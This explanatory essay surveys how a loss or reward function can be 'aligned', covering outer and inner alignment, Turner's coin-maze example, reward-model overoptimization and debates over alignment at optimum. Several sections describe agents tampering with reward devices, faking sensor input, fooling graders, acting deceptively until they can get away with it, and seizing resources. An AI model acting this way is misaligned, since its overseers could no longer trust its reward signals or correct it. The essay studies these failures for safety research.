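# What it means for a loss function to be aligned with an intended goal, and what each meaning predicts about generalisation

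## What is a loss function, and in what senses can it be called aligned?

A loss function assigns a number to a machine-learning model's output during training, with lower numbers for better outputs. A modern neural network has millions or billions of internal numbers, called weights, that engineers cannot set by hand. Instead, they write a loss function, collect examples, and let an algorithm adjust the weights until the loss on those examples is low. In reinforcement learning, where a model acts in an environment and is scored on the results, the counterpart is a reward function, for which higher is better. Reversing the sign of a reward turns it into a loss, so most claims about one also apply to the other.

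People who work on AI alignment, the attempt to build systems that do what their designers want, often call a loss function "aligned" or "misaligned" with a goal. "Aligned" has at least four meanings here, and a loss function can be aligned in one sense but misaligned in another.

### How a loss trains a model

A language model, for example, is trained to predict the next word of a text. At each position, it outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary. The standard loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. The loss is about 0.11 if that probability was 0.9, 0.69 if it was 0.5, and 4.6 if it was 0.01.

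The number alone changes nothing. The training algorithm works out, for each weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight grew a little, and then moves the weight a small distance the other way:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}$$

Here ℓ is the loss, w is one weight, and η is a step size that the engineers choose. If the slope for a weight is 2 and the step size is 0.01, the weight goes down by 0.02. Training repeats this gradient step many times, each time on a few new examples. Once training ends, the network no longer uses the loss function. It computes its outputs from its weights and would run just as well if someone deleted the loss code.

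Training on reward takes an extra step, because the reward may come from something that can't be differentiated, such as a person pressing a button. In one common family of methods, called policy gradients, the algorithm lets the model act, records the reward, and changes the weights so that actions that came before high reward become more probable in similar situations. Researchers call a trained model a policy when they treat it as a rule from situations to actions.

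Which examples the loss function grades matters as much as how it grades them. The training distribution is the range of situations, with their frequencies, from which the training examples come. For a model h and a training distribution D, training tries to make the average loss small:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[\ell(h, x)]$$

A model can have a low average loss and still fail in some situations. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the example of a cow detector that engineers train and test on pictures of cows in grassy fields. The detector may come to rely on the grass and then miss a cow standing on sand. The cow on sand is out of distribution, meaning that the training distribution never or almost never produces such situations. How often a situation occurs in training also matters. A driving model that learns by imitating human drivers can lower its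 average loss by predicting more exactly where in a wide road a human would steer, while getting worse at handling hazards, which are too rare to affect the average much.

Learning theory has theorems that limit how much worse a model can do on fresh examples than on its training examples. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, explained on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, that he does not rely on them because many assume that both sets of examples are drawn independently from one distribution. That assumption fails in practice because the situations a model meets in use differ from its training data, if only in their date. Hubinger argued that continuing to train the model during use does not remove the problem, because the model still has to act on each new situation before anyone can correct it.

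### Outer and inner alignment

Most people discuss these matters in vocabulary from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which is about trained models that are themselves optimisers. To compute an output, such a model searches through possible plans or actions and picks one that scores high by some criterion represented inside the network. The paper calls the model a mesa-optimiser ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta") and the criterion its mesa-objective. Engineers write the loss function, but the mesa-objective is whatever criterion training happened to find that did well on the training examples.

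The loss function may differ from what the designers intended, and the mesa-objective may differ from the loss function. Outer alignment, in the paper's words, means "aligning the specified loss function with the intended goal". Inner alignment means aligning the mesa-objective with the loss function.

The usual illustration of the outer gap is King Midas, and *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of lecture notes, uses it. Midas wishes for everything he touches to turn to gold. The fault is in the wish itself, which is granted exactly and so turns his food, water and daughter to gold. To illustrate the inner gap, Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained in mazes where every door happens to be red, with a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent might go to a blue door, but it might equally go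 to the red objects, because an agent that had pursued redness all along would have earned the same training score.

The definition of outer alignment uses the word it is supposed to explain, and later definitions change the verb without adding a test. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Outer Alignment*, by markovial, Pace and Dakara, calls the problem intuitive enough to understand and defines it as whether the loss function is "aligned with the intended goal of its designers". Richard Ngo's *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022) starts from a reward function that "captures" human preferences, and part 10 of Steven Byrnes's *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* (2022) has rewards that "agree with what we want". None of these definitions specifies what to look for, in the code or in the trained network, to find out whether a preference has been captured. The Midas story helps less than it seems to,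 because a wish is a sentence whose content can be compared with what the king really wanted, while a loss function returns a number such as 0.69.

### Four uses of "loss"

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, asked in 2022 what it means for a loss function to be "aligned with" human goals. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* (Turner, 2022) distinguishes four things people mean when they talk about loss.

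The physical loss is the computation as it actually runs on a machine, including the number it stores. A bug can change it, and so can anyone or anything with access to the right piece of memory. The mathematical loss is the idealised function together with an idealised distribution of data. People prove theorems about this loss, and nothing that happens to the computer can change it. For a program that reads handwritten digits, it would consist of a set of perfect 28-by-28 grey-scale images with their true labels, plus the formula for cross-entropy.

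People also describe a loss function as representing, encoding or being aligned with a goal, a usage that Turner finds obscure and would rather drop. They also speak of an agent that cares about low loss, which is a claim about how a trained model makes its decisions and is itself ambiguous. The model might act to keep a low number in a certain memory location, or to make its predictions match what later happens.

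### Four readings of "aligned"

Turner tests the obscure usage with the example of a novel-writing machine. He offers three possible accounts of what a listener should expect to observe if somebody announces a loss function that is perfectly aligned with the goal "write good novels".

On the physical reading, the physical loss can be low only if the intended result has happened. If the goal is a good novel, for example, the machine never stores a low number unless the agent has written one. This condition links the contents of a computer's memory to events outside it, and it must hold however the number was produced.

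On the optimum reading, a loss function is aligned if its designers would want every model that minimises the mathematical loss. For the novels, this means that only text like that found in good novels reaches the minimum in some idealised version of the learning problem, though Turner reasonably asks which version. Hubinger has defined outer alignment this way in a comment that Turner reproduces, where he calls an objective outer aligned if all models that are optimal under it "in the limit of perfect optimization and unlimited data" are aligned.

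Under the production reading, a loss is aligned if training with it in a given setup yields a model with the intended cognition. "Cognition" here covers the computations inside the model that select its outputs, including any goals it represents. Turner's more practical version for the novels is that people end up with a language model they can easily prompt for high-quality novels. A model could meet this version without having the intended cognition, since it might write good novels for reasons its designers would dislike. *Misaligned by Design* (2025), a paper on systems that classify things, such as chest complaints into pneumonia and not pneumonia, uses a related definition. Its "external alignment" holds if the loss function produces a model which, combined with a rule for turning the model's output into a decision, maximises the human's expected utility. This definition concerns how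 good the decisions are and does not mention the cognition behind them.

On a fourth reading, the feedback reading, a loss is aligned if it scores good behaviour better than bad in the situations met in training. For example, if someone grades a machine's drafts, the loss is aligned if the better drafts among those graded got the better marks. This reading comes from work by Rohin Shah and Ngo. *Pop quiz* (Shah, 2023) describes a way of sorting failures that begins by asking whether the feedback on the actual training data was bad. Ngo likewise distinguishes failures that come mainly from incorrect training rewards from those that come mainly from how the policy generalises.

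### The coin maze

A second example from Turner is simple enough to distinguish these readings. An agent with a body runs through mazes, each with a gold coin at the end. A person watches through one-way glass and presses a reward button when the agent seems to have solved the maze honestly and touched the coin. The designers want an agent that seeks gold coins.

Two features of the set-up cause trouble. First, every training maze ends in a gold coin, so the record of button presses fits "reward for touching a metal disc" as well as "reward for touching a gold coin". Second, the person presses the button based on what they see through the window, so an agent could replace the window with a convincing screen and show a film of itself touching the gold coin while it actually touched a silver one. This is a problem even if the agent never did it in training.

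Suppose that during training the person pressed the button whenever the agent reached the gold coin honestly, and only then. Is the reward aligned with the intended goal?

The reward is aligned on the feedback reading but not on the physical reading, because the trick with the screen would bring a button press without a gold coin. On the optimum reading, the answer depends on which mazes the idealised problem contains. If the agent can install a screen in some of them, and doing so earns at least as much as running the maze honestly, then at least one of the best-scoring policies cheats. On the production reading, the answer depends on the agent that training produces. Turner asks us to imagine that this training produced an agent which, in every situation it could realistically get into, reliably reaches any gold coin it believes to be nearby and ignores silver coins and yellow objects.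 If so, the reward is aligned on this reading, even though a screen could have fooled the person.

These four verdicts on the button matter because people call a reward aligned to predict what the agent will do next. Suppose we put the agent in a new maze, with a silver coin halfway along and the gold coin at the end. If the reward were aligned in the physical sense, we could infer from a button press that the agent had touched the gold coin, but we could not infer that it would try to touch it. If the reward were aligned in the optimum sense, we could infer how a perfect reward-maximiser would behave, but the agent in the maze may not be one.

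Correct feedback gives us information only about the old mazes. What the agent does at the silver coin then depends on the inductive bias of the training setup, meaning whatever in the architecture, starting weights, data order or optimiser favours one solution over others that fit the training data equally well. Only the production reading directly predicts what the agent will do, which is walk past the silver coin, but inspecting the button can't establish that this reading holds.

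*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) formalises this difficulty by distinguishing the utility that observers can measure, Y, from the utility that the AI system acts on, Y*. In the maze, Y would be the button presses and Y* whatever steers the agent. The paper concludes that without an assumption about how the two are related, observers can infer nothing about the action the system intends out of distribution. With a suitable assumption, even one that leaves the exact relation open, they may be able to bound its behaviour. A record of correct button presses is evidence about Y, so any prediction about the silver coin needs a further reason to think that Y* varies with Y.

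## Can a loss be low only when the intended result has happened?

If the person behind the glass could press the button only after the agent had touched a gold coin, nobody would need to know what steers the agent. The count of presses would equal the count of coins. This is the property that the physical reading of "aligned" asks for. With L for the stored number and ε for the level below which it counts as low, it requires that

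$$L \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the intended result has happened}$$

in every situation that could physically arise.

A loss that is low only when the intended result has happened would give a very strong guarantee. Any system that really minimises the loss, meaning that it gets L below ε wherever it can, would bring about the intended result in all those situations, including ones absent from the training distribution. This would hold whatever the system's inductive bias or internal cognition. The guarantee doesn't cover a system that fails to reach a low loss or doesn't try to. A loss computed by a broken machine that always stores a high number also meets the condition, so a useful loss must be able to go low when the result has happened.

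### Forging the score

Turner argues that nobody can build a loss that is low only when the intended result has happened. He states the argument for a score where higher is better. Any scoring procedure has to run in the real world, on a computer or through a person with a button. Even if it returns large numbers whenever the AI does what its designers want, altering the device would make the number larger still. So an agent that searches a wide enough range of actions for the highest output will find tampering, or something else unrelated to the goal that scores even higher.

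The screen trick in the coin maze shows that an agent can do this without touching the wiring, because the person presses a working button in good faith.

The guarantee fails if even one physically possible situation gives a good score without the intended result, and it is hard to think of a device that rules out all such situations. Turner's further claim, that a search for the highest score ends in tampering, also requires tampering to score higher than honest play. Tampering can't do so if the device has a maximum score that honest play already reaches with certainty. The claim also applies only to systems that search for high scores, and whether training produces such systems is a separate question.

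### Why penalties don't help

An obvious repair is to make the procedure penalise tampering. Turner replies that the penalties last only until the tampering succeeds, after which the altered procedure returns whatever the agent likes. Suppose that honest play earns 1 a step for 1,000 steps. Tampering costs 50 a step for 5 steps and then yields 100 a step for the remaining 995:

$$\text{honest: } 1{,}000 \times 1 = 1{,}000$$

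$$\text{tampering: } 5 \times (-50) + 995 \times 100 = 99{,}250$$

The designers would have to raise the penalty above 19,700 a step to make honesty the better plan. That penalty would be enough only if the altered device couldn't return more than 100, but an agent that can write 100 into a register can probably write a million there too.

Whether tampering scores higher than honest play depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Over seven steps, tampering totals −50 and honest play 7, but over eight steps they total 50 and 8. It also depends on discounting, where the agent multiplies the value of a reward by a factor γ for each step of delay. With these numbers and a long run, tampering is worth more if 150γ⁵ is greater than 51, which requires γ above about 0.81. At γ = 0.8, tampering is worth about −4 and honest play 5, while at γ = 0.9 they are worth about 386 and 10. Turner therefore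 states his argument for an agent that maximises the average score over time, a discounted sum with γ close to 1, or the score at some late date.

The sum also assumes that nobody switches the agent off or repairs the device, and that the agent values the numbers the device will return after the change. A different design can remove that last assumption.

### Tampering in a small formal world

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two kinds of forgery. In reward function tampering, the agent changes the program that computes the reward, the program's output, or the feedback used to train the program. In input tampering, the agent leaves the program intact but corrupts the information that reaches it, as with the screen in the maze. They say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can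 do so and the event would raise the reward it receives.

Their running example is a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. The designers want diamonds, and no rocks, in a goal area. The reward at time t is

$$R_t = \theta_{\text{diamond},t} \cdot (\text{diamonds in goal}) + \theta_{\text{rock},t} \cdot (\text{rocks in goal})$$

The intended values are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. At the start, the program wrongly rewards rocks instead of diamonds, and the agent can correct this by visiting a user standing in the grid. But each value θ also has its own tile, and the agent flips it between −1 and +1 by standing there. A standard reward-maximising agent does best by setting both values to +1 and then collecting both rocks and diamonds.

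The remedy, which Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber, is to have the agent judge its plans by its current reward function. If Θₜ stands for the settings of the reward program at time t, an agent at time k adds up R(Sₜ; Θₖ) over future states Sₜ, whereas a standard agent adds up R(Sₜ; Θₜ). In the penalty example, if the original program would give at most 1 for any later step, the tampering plan now scores at most −250 + 995 = 745, which is less than honest play scores.

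The remedy solves the arithmetic problem, and the agent no longer maximises the stored number. But that number is as easy to forge as before, so the physical reading still fails.

Whether the agent tries to influence its reward function depends on how it plans. If it uses its current reward function but takes into account that a changed function would steer its later actions, it has a reason to protect the current one. In the grid, it therefore avoids the user and goes on gathering rocks. If it instead plans as though its current function would govern all its later actions, it doesn't avoid the user or touch the tiles, and it gathers diamonds as intended. Everitt and colleagues show that this second agent has no instrumental goal to influence the reward function, provided that the function affects the world only through the agent's actions and that rewards depend only on the state of the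 world. They accept that real systems may not fully satisfy these assumptions.

In the input-tampering example, the agent can stick pictures of diamonds on its own camera lens. One remedy is to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs about where the diamonds are, since an agent needs accurate beliefs to plan well even when its camera shows fakes. This works only if the reward program can interpret those beliefs correctly. Another remedy is to reward the agent only for one exact sequence of moves (in this grid, one step up, then steps to the right, then a stop). Inside the toy world this comes close to satisfying the physical reading, but the designers must already know a policy that does the task, and could more easily have programmed it directly. This second remedy also doesn't stop an agent from replacing the reward program itself.

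Engineers could also try to isolate or encrypt the reward process. Everitt and colleagues don't expect such defences to hold indefinitely as agents become more capable. Their own design principles avoid this arms race between engineers and agents, but leave open how to specify a good reward function.

### Robust grading

Turner thinks the function would have to meet too high a standard even if nobody could touch the device and the agent optimised a fixed mathematical function. He uses "robust grading" for the attempt to write a loss function that captures what people want so well that even a smart agent could safely optimise it directly. The grader then has to give the right mark to every plan the agent is smart enough to consider.

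Turner's example is an agent that is supposed to make diamonds. The grader estimates how many diamonds a very intelligent person would expect from a given plan. An agent that values the grade picks the plan with the highest one. A plan that makes no diamonds but would convince the person that it leads to a trillion therefore beats a plan that would really make a million. An agent that values diamonds themselves also compares plans, but it gains nothing by finding one that merely looks good. Turner compares the grade-seeking agent to a sociopath who cares only about making toasters, in a world where the only way to make toasters is to make diamonds.

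Turner is 95 per cent confident that graders will give some inputs high scores for reasons unrelated to what their designers wanted to grade. His reasons are that the space of inputs is exponentially large, the agent searching it is assumed to be superintelligent, and real-world tasks lack clear-cut criteria. He makes an exception for chess, because the whole position is visible and a program can check who won. There he is content to reward winning and let training produce the strategy.

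Turner argues against making the grader smarter along with the agent, as some people hope to do. He objects that the grader would have to stay ahead of the agent on every plan at every stage, and that one part of the system would be working to fool another. He would rather train the agent to value diamonds directly, which doesn't require a grader whose score is safe to maximise.

Turner's figure of 95 per cent is a judgement about superintelligent search, which nobody can yet test. He also considers the objection that some gameable objectives may be harder to game than others, and answers that the difference disappears under strong enough optimisation. Researchers have measured what happens under weaker optimisation.

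### What happens when people optimise a learned score

A reward model is a network that engineers train to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. They then use its score to improve a language model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this affects the quality the score is supposed to track. Because human judgements are expensive, they replaced the human with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of these pairs.

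They optimised answers against a proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n, draws n answers from the language model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods the true reward first rose and then fell as they optimised harder against the proxy. They described its path in terms of a distance d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the optimised model's output probabilities have moved from the original's:

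$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. With best-of-n, the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the gain is zero. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data with n up to 1,000, then found that it also held for n up to 60,000.

If a proxy were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy score would partly select for noise. The true reward would then lag behind the proxy but would never fall. Since it did fall, the proxies' errors must have had some other structure. The true reward also falls under best-of-n, where no model is trained to raise the score, so selecting outputs by their score is enough to exploit the proxy's errors.

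These models could only write answers to prompts, so the experiment provides evidence about robust grading but little about tampering with a device. It gives some support to the idea that safety comes in degrees. Larger proxies and proxies trained on more comparisons gave higher true reward, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. An explicit penalty for moving away from the original model had about the same effect as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

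The problem persists without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on preference data, using GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for the true reward.

Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for how the amount of preference data matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a limit K on the divergence, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

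$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}$$

They prove this for an idealised problem in which each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true reward. They test it using a reward model of 70 billion parameters in place of the human, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the best true reward reached, while a straight line in M explained 57.1 per cent. Plain log M explained 99.0 per cent, so for that proxy the evidence for the square root is weaker than the evidence for the logarithm.

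Either way, progress is slow. When M goes from 600 to 300,000, the square root of its logarithm grows by only about 40 per cent. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the divergence limit should grow in step with log M, because a looser limit risks over-optimising the proxy. They again used a model as the "human", and they reweighted or selected sampled answers without training a policy. They leave human preferences and policy training to future work.

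### Christiano's replies

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, thinks the demand for an exact score is too strong. Turner reports his response to a draft of the essay: reward only needs to correlate with what humans value on the states the agent can reach, well enough that the agent can't predict where the two differ. If the agent in the maze can't build a screen, it doesn't matter that a screen would fool the person. It also doesn't matter much if the person sometimes presses the button by mistake, as long as the agent can't predict when and so can't plan around the mistakes.

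This is a much more reasonable requirement for a reward, but it guarantees less. What an agent can reach and predict depends on its abilities, so a reward that meets the condition for one agent may not meet it for a more capable successor, or for the same agent with new tools. Designers may also misjudge what an agent can reach. For example, Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of *Super Mario* that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could use it to set its own score. A limit on divergence is a rough practical version of Christiano's condition, because it keeps the model close to answers for which the proxy is still fairly reliable.

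Christiano has also pointed out that the physical implementation matters most when the loss depends on what happens after the system acts. In imitation learning, the training data already contains the right answer, and the loss depends only on the probability the model gave to it. Nobody carries out the model's output before the loss is computed. A tendency to interfere with the computer would not lower the loss on any such example, so gradient descent does not select for it. Christiano says the same of process-based feedback, which scores the steps a system takes rather than their measured results.

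He allows for exceptions, since a policy could still act in the world to change the learning process itself, and a pattern of cognition that acquires resources might spread whatever loss function the engineers chose. Feedback on single steps can also produce the errors that Gao and colleagues measured. If a person or a reward model scores each step, the system isn't rewarded for the step's later effects on the scoring machine, but it can still be rewarded for a step that looks better than it is.

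## Would every model that minimises the loss be one we want?

The optimum reading avoids the problem of tampering, because it concerns only the mathematical loss. Let f be a model, D the distribution of inputs x with correct answers y, and A the set of models that the designers would accept. The loss is aligned on this reading if

$$\operatorname*{arg\,min}_{f}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}[\ell(f(x),y)]\ \subseteq\ A$$

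The left-hand side is the set of all models with the lowest possible average loss. Every model in that set must be in A, but A may also contain models with higher average loss.

A loss with no minimum trivially meets the condition that every model minimising it is one we want, since no model minimises it. Cross-entropy can lack a minimum. If a question has one certain answer, the loss falls towards zero as the model's probability for that answer approaches 1, but a standard network never outputs exactly 1.

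### How Hubinger's definition changed

Hubinger reached this definition in stages. The 2019 phrase about aligning the loss function with the intended goal left "aligned" unexplained, as he acknowledged early the next year. He considered requiring the loss to match the goal exactly, apart from constants, but thought that too strict. He also considered what amounts to the production reading, but that can't be used to judge a loss on its own. He wanted to be able to do this because people tend to keep using a loss function after they have replaced the networks they trained with it. For example, engineers still train image classifiers, but they soon replaced plain convolutional networks with better designs.

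He therefore called a loss "outer aligned at optimum" if all the models that perform optimally on it are at least trying to do what we want. He admitted that practical training never reaches perfect loss, but he cared about the perfect case because of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking its target once people optimise it hard. If every model with perfect loss is acceptable, the loss can't fail as a proxy when it is fully minimised, though it can still fail before then.

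*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, May 2020) used a looser test, which is whether we would like a model that was trying to optimise the loss. A model can minimise the loss without trying to. In the coin maze, an agent that wants gold coins can earn a perfect score without caring about the button. The looser test applies only to an agent that does care about the button, and that agent would install the screen if that were easier.

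In November, *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology* (Hubinger, 2020) went back to defining outer alignment in terms of optimal performance. It calls an objective outer aligned if all models that perform optimally on it "in the limit of perfect training and infinite data" are intent aligned. A model is intent aligned if the best policy for its "behavioural objective" would take no actions that we would judge bad. The behavioural objective is the goal that perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from what an agent does, would recover from the model's behaviour. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who works on mathematical theory, found it far from clear what "perfect" could mean here, and wanted the concepts made precise in at least a toy model.

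Hubinger applied the optimum reading to several ways of training AI, asking how a model that performed perfectly would behave under each. In imitative amplification, engineers train a model to imitate a person who can consult the model while answering. A perfect imitator would behave like a huge tree of people consulting one another, and Hubinger thinks there is a good case that such a tree would be aligned if the people were carefully instructed. In approval-based amplification, the model produces whatever that person would approve of. He is less hopeful about this, since a model could win approval with convincing but bad answers. He has similar doubts about debate, where two models argue before a human judge, because nobody knows what optimal play looks like.

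### Models with the same answers and different side effects

A reader of the early definition objected that almost no loss could meet it. Any optimal model could have a copy that breaks into the operating system as it starts up and then gives exactly the same answers. If the loss depends only on the answers, the copy gets the same score, so it is also optimal despite being unacceptable. The reader allowed an exception for losses that depend on more than the output, such as those that include a penalty on the model's weights.

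Hubinger replied that "output" should include every channel through which the model affects the world. This makes the definition coherent but doesn't solve the problem for ordinary losses. If the output consists of an answer and its side effects, but the loss depends only on the answer, the copy still minimises the loss. To rule the copy out, the loss would also have to score the side effects correctly, which is close to what the physical reading required.

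Lukas Finnveden, who wrote a reply to Hubinger's view of prediction, prefers to ignore side channels when deciding whether a loss is aligned at optimum. Shah objected that the answer then depends on which actions the imagined model has available. Shah would call a system safe if it has no unsafe action to take, and wouldn't ask whether it is aligned.

Shah tested the concept of alignment at optimum on an image classifier whose engineers swap the labels for cats and dogs, or label humans as gorillas. If the loss is still aligned at optimum in both cases, the concept seems meaningless to him. If it is aligned in neither, the original loss isn't aligned either, because someone could always improve its categories. Finnveden answered that he would call the bad classifier aligned but less useful, though he had some sympathy for the view that alignment doesn't apply to classifiers.

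### Memorised answers

In a footnote to *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology*, Hubinger says "perfect training and infinite data" means that the model has optimal loss on every data point it ever encounters, including those it meets in use. Ngo suggested changing this to every data point the model *could* encounter, because a model will only ever meet a finite number of inputs and could simply memorise them. Hubinger declined because "could" introduces a counterfactual that is harder to define, and he only needs the model to give the right answers to inputs it actually receives.

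Another reader argued that a table of memorised answers can always achieve perfect loss on finite data, but doesn't seem to be trying to do what anyone wants. If no such table counts as aligned, then no objective is outer aligned.

A lookup table with a good answer to everything anyone will ever ask would do little harm. But engineers can't train a model on questions that nobody has asked yet, and a table that covers only the training questions may return anything for a new one. Hubinger includes in the data every input the model will receive over its working life, which assumes that the model has already generalised perfectly. He never counts deception as an outer alignment failure for the same reason. A model that behaves well only until it can get away with something worse must give a bad answer at some point, so it isn't optimal over all the data.

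### Could a perfect predictor be dangerous?

Hubinger doubts that a perfect predictor would be acceptable, and two of his 11 proposals depend on whether it would be. In microscope AI, engineers train a network to predict some data and then study the network to see what it learned about the data. In STEM AI, they train a model only on problems in science, engineering and mathematics. He thinks neither proposal is likely to be outer aligned.

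For microscope AI, Hubinger relies on Christiano's argument that the universal prior is malign. This prior is an idealised starting point for prediction that covers every program that might be generating the data, with more weight on shorter programs. Some of these programs might simulate worlds with intelligent inhabitants, who could predict the data well for a while and then slant their predictions to gain influence over whoever relies on them. Hubinger adds that no computer can carry out the full calculation, and that practical approximations might be harmless. For STEM AI, he worries that the best possible problem-solver would have reasons to acquire resources in ways that harm people.

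Finnveden replies that a predictor with optimal loss on every data point cannot work against anyone. If it answers every scientific question correctly, any slanted answer would be a mistake, so the predictor would no longer be optimal. The inhabitants of a simulated world can do damage only by predicting badly at some point. He also points out that imitating a person is a way of predicting what they will do, so if prediction fails the test, so does imitative amplification, which Hubinger favours.

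Shah agreed about the universal prior, since the worry is about what a predictor does after finite data, and infinite data removes that worry. But he thought the literal optimum of "do the best possible science" would still take over the world to get computers and laboratories. Finnveden answered that this depends on what "optimal" means. A model that minimises total loss over all of history might seize control to give itself easy questions, but a model that predicts each word correctly gains nothing by doing so. He thinks ordinary training on fixed examples selects for the second kind of model.

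He makes an exception for predictions that change what they predict. If people act on a model's forecasts, the model might get the lowest loss by issuing forecasts that make the world more predictable. These could include forecasts that lead to human extinction, because a world without people would be very predictable.

Finnveden's argument works when every input has one correct answer that the model can't influence. In other cases, the meaning of "optimal" is unclear. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned from internet text but can receive far more prompts than the internet contains. Defining its best response to a new prompt requires imagining a source of further text. Finnveden considers how people would continue the text if they became very good at predicting it. He also considers all the ways history might have gone since some past date if quantum events had turned out differently.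 These sources could give different optimal answers to the same prompt.

### The loss, the data and the prior

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks that a loss function has no alignment of its own to assess. He argued this in a comment on Abram Demski's *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021). Suppose a classifier learns to label statements true (1) or false (0), and someone makes the loss function swap the labels before it computes the error. Everyone would blame the loss function. But if someone leaves the loss alone and swaps the labels in the dataset, the result is exactly the same:

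$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}[\ell(f(x),1-y)] = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D'}[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

Here D′ is D with its labels swapped. Wentworth concludes that designers must specify the objective, the data and the prior (the learner's starting assumptions, if it has any) together. If they do this well, the global optimum is good by construction, and the only inner alignment problem left is that the search for it may be imperfect.

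Demski agreed that a problem can involve both the objective and the search, but he resisted this division. Wentworth has in mind an optimiser that has all the information it needs to score each candidate. Demski thinks a learner usually lacks some of that information and has to fill it in. He would attribute many inner alignment problems to how the learner does this, which depends on its inductive bias, meaning the prior and the search together.

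Wentworth's equation is hard to dispute, since D appears in the definition of the optimum. It follows that "aligned" describes a loss function together with a data distribution. But the designers can't specify D as freely as this suggests, because they have examples only from the situations they can sample. If p(x) is the frequency of input x, the average loss is

$$\sum_x p(x)\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x),y)\mid x]$$

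If f can be any function, it can minimise each term of the sum separately. An input's frequency p(x) then doesn't affect which outputs are optimal, as long as p(x) is above zero. Where p(x) is zero, the term disappears and every output is optimal. Demski's point about missing information applies to exactly these inputs.

### Three policies with the same training score

Suppose each training maze has only one coin, a gold one in the top-right cell. The agent earns 1 if it finishes on the gold coin and 0 otherwise. Each test maze has one gold coin and one silver coin in two different cells, chosen at random from ten. The two coins are equally likely to be nearer to the agent, and the agent finishes at the cell it heads for.

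| Policy | Training mazes | Test mazes | 99% training, 1% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the gold coin | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.000 |
| Go to the nearest metal disc | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.995 |
| Go to the top-right cell | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.991 |

All three policies are optimal on the training mazes. If D contains only those mazes, the reward isn't aligned on the optimum reading, because the designers wouldn't want two of its three maximisers. If D also contains the test mazes, only "go to the gold coin" earns the full reward, and the reward looks aligned. But including the test mazes in D doesn't change which mazes the agent trains in, and its behaviour in those is compatible with any row of the table. Researchers have trained agents that made mistakes like the one in the bottom row.

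Putting some of the new mazes into training helps. The final column shows the average rewards if 1 per cent of training mazes are of the new kind. "Go to the gold coin" is now the only optimum among the three policies, but its lead is so small that a training run that stops at an average reward of 0.99 could have found any of them. With ten new mazes in the training set, the nearest-disc policy gets all ten right about one time in a thousand, so a perfect score on them would be good evidence against it. That score would not be evidence against a fourth policy that differs from gold-seeking only in mazes nobody has built.

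### Rewards that share their best policies

Different rewards can also have the same optimal policies, but the small rewards for progress that engineers often add to speed up learning can change which policy is best. In an example from Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a cyclist loses 1 for each step and earns 100 at the goal. If engineers add 3 for every step towards the goal, a step forward earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so each trip forward and back earns 1. Without discounting, the cyclist does better to loop for ever than to reach the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm described a similar result in a more complicated bicycle simulation in 1998. They rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but didn't punish it for driving away, and it drove in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

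The solution comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add to each step from s to s′ the reward

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

If the cyclist's successive positions have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9, a step forward still earns 2, but a step back now costs 4. A loop costs 2, just as it did before anyone added the bonus. In general, the additions cancel along any path. For a discount factor below 1 and a path without end, they sum to

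$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

This total depends only on where the agent starts, so it can't change how policies rank. Ng and colleagues also show that any other kind of addition may lead to worse policies, unless one makes further assumptions about the environment.

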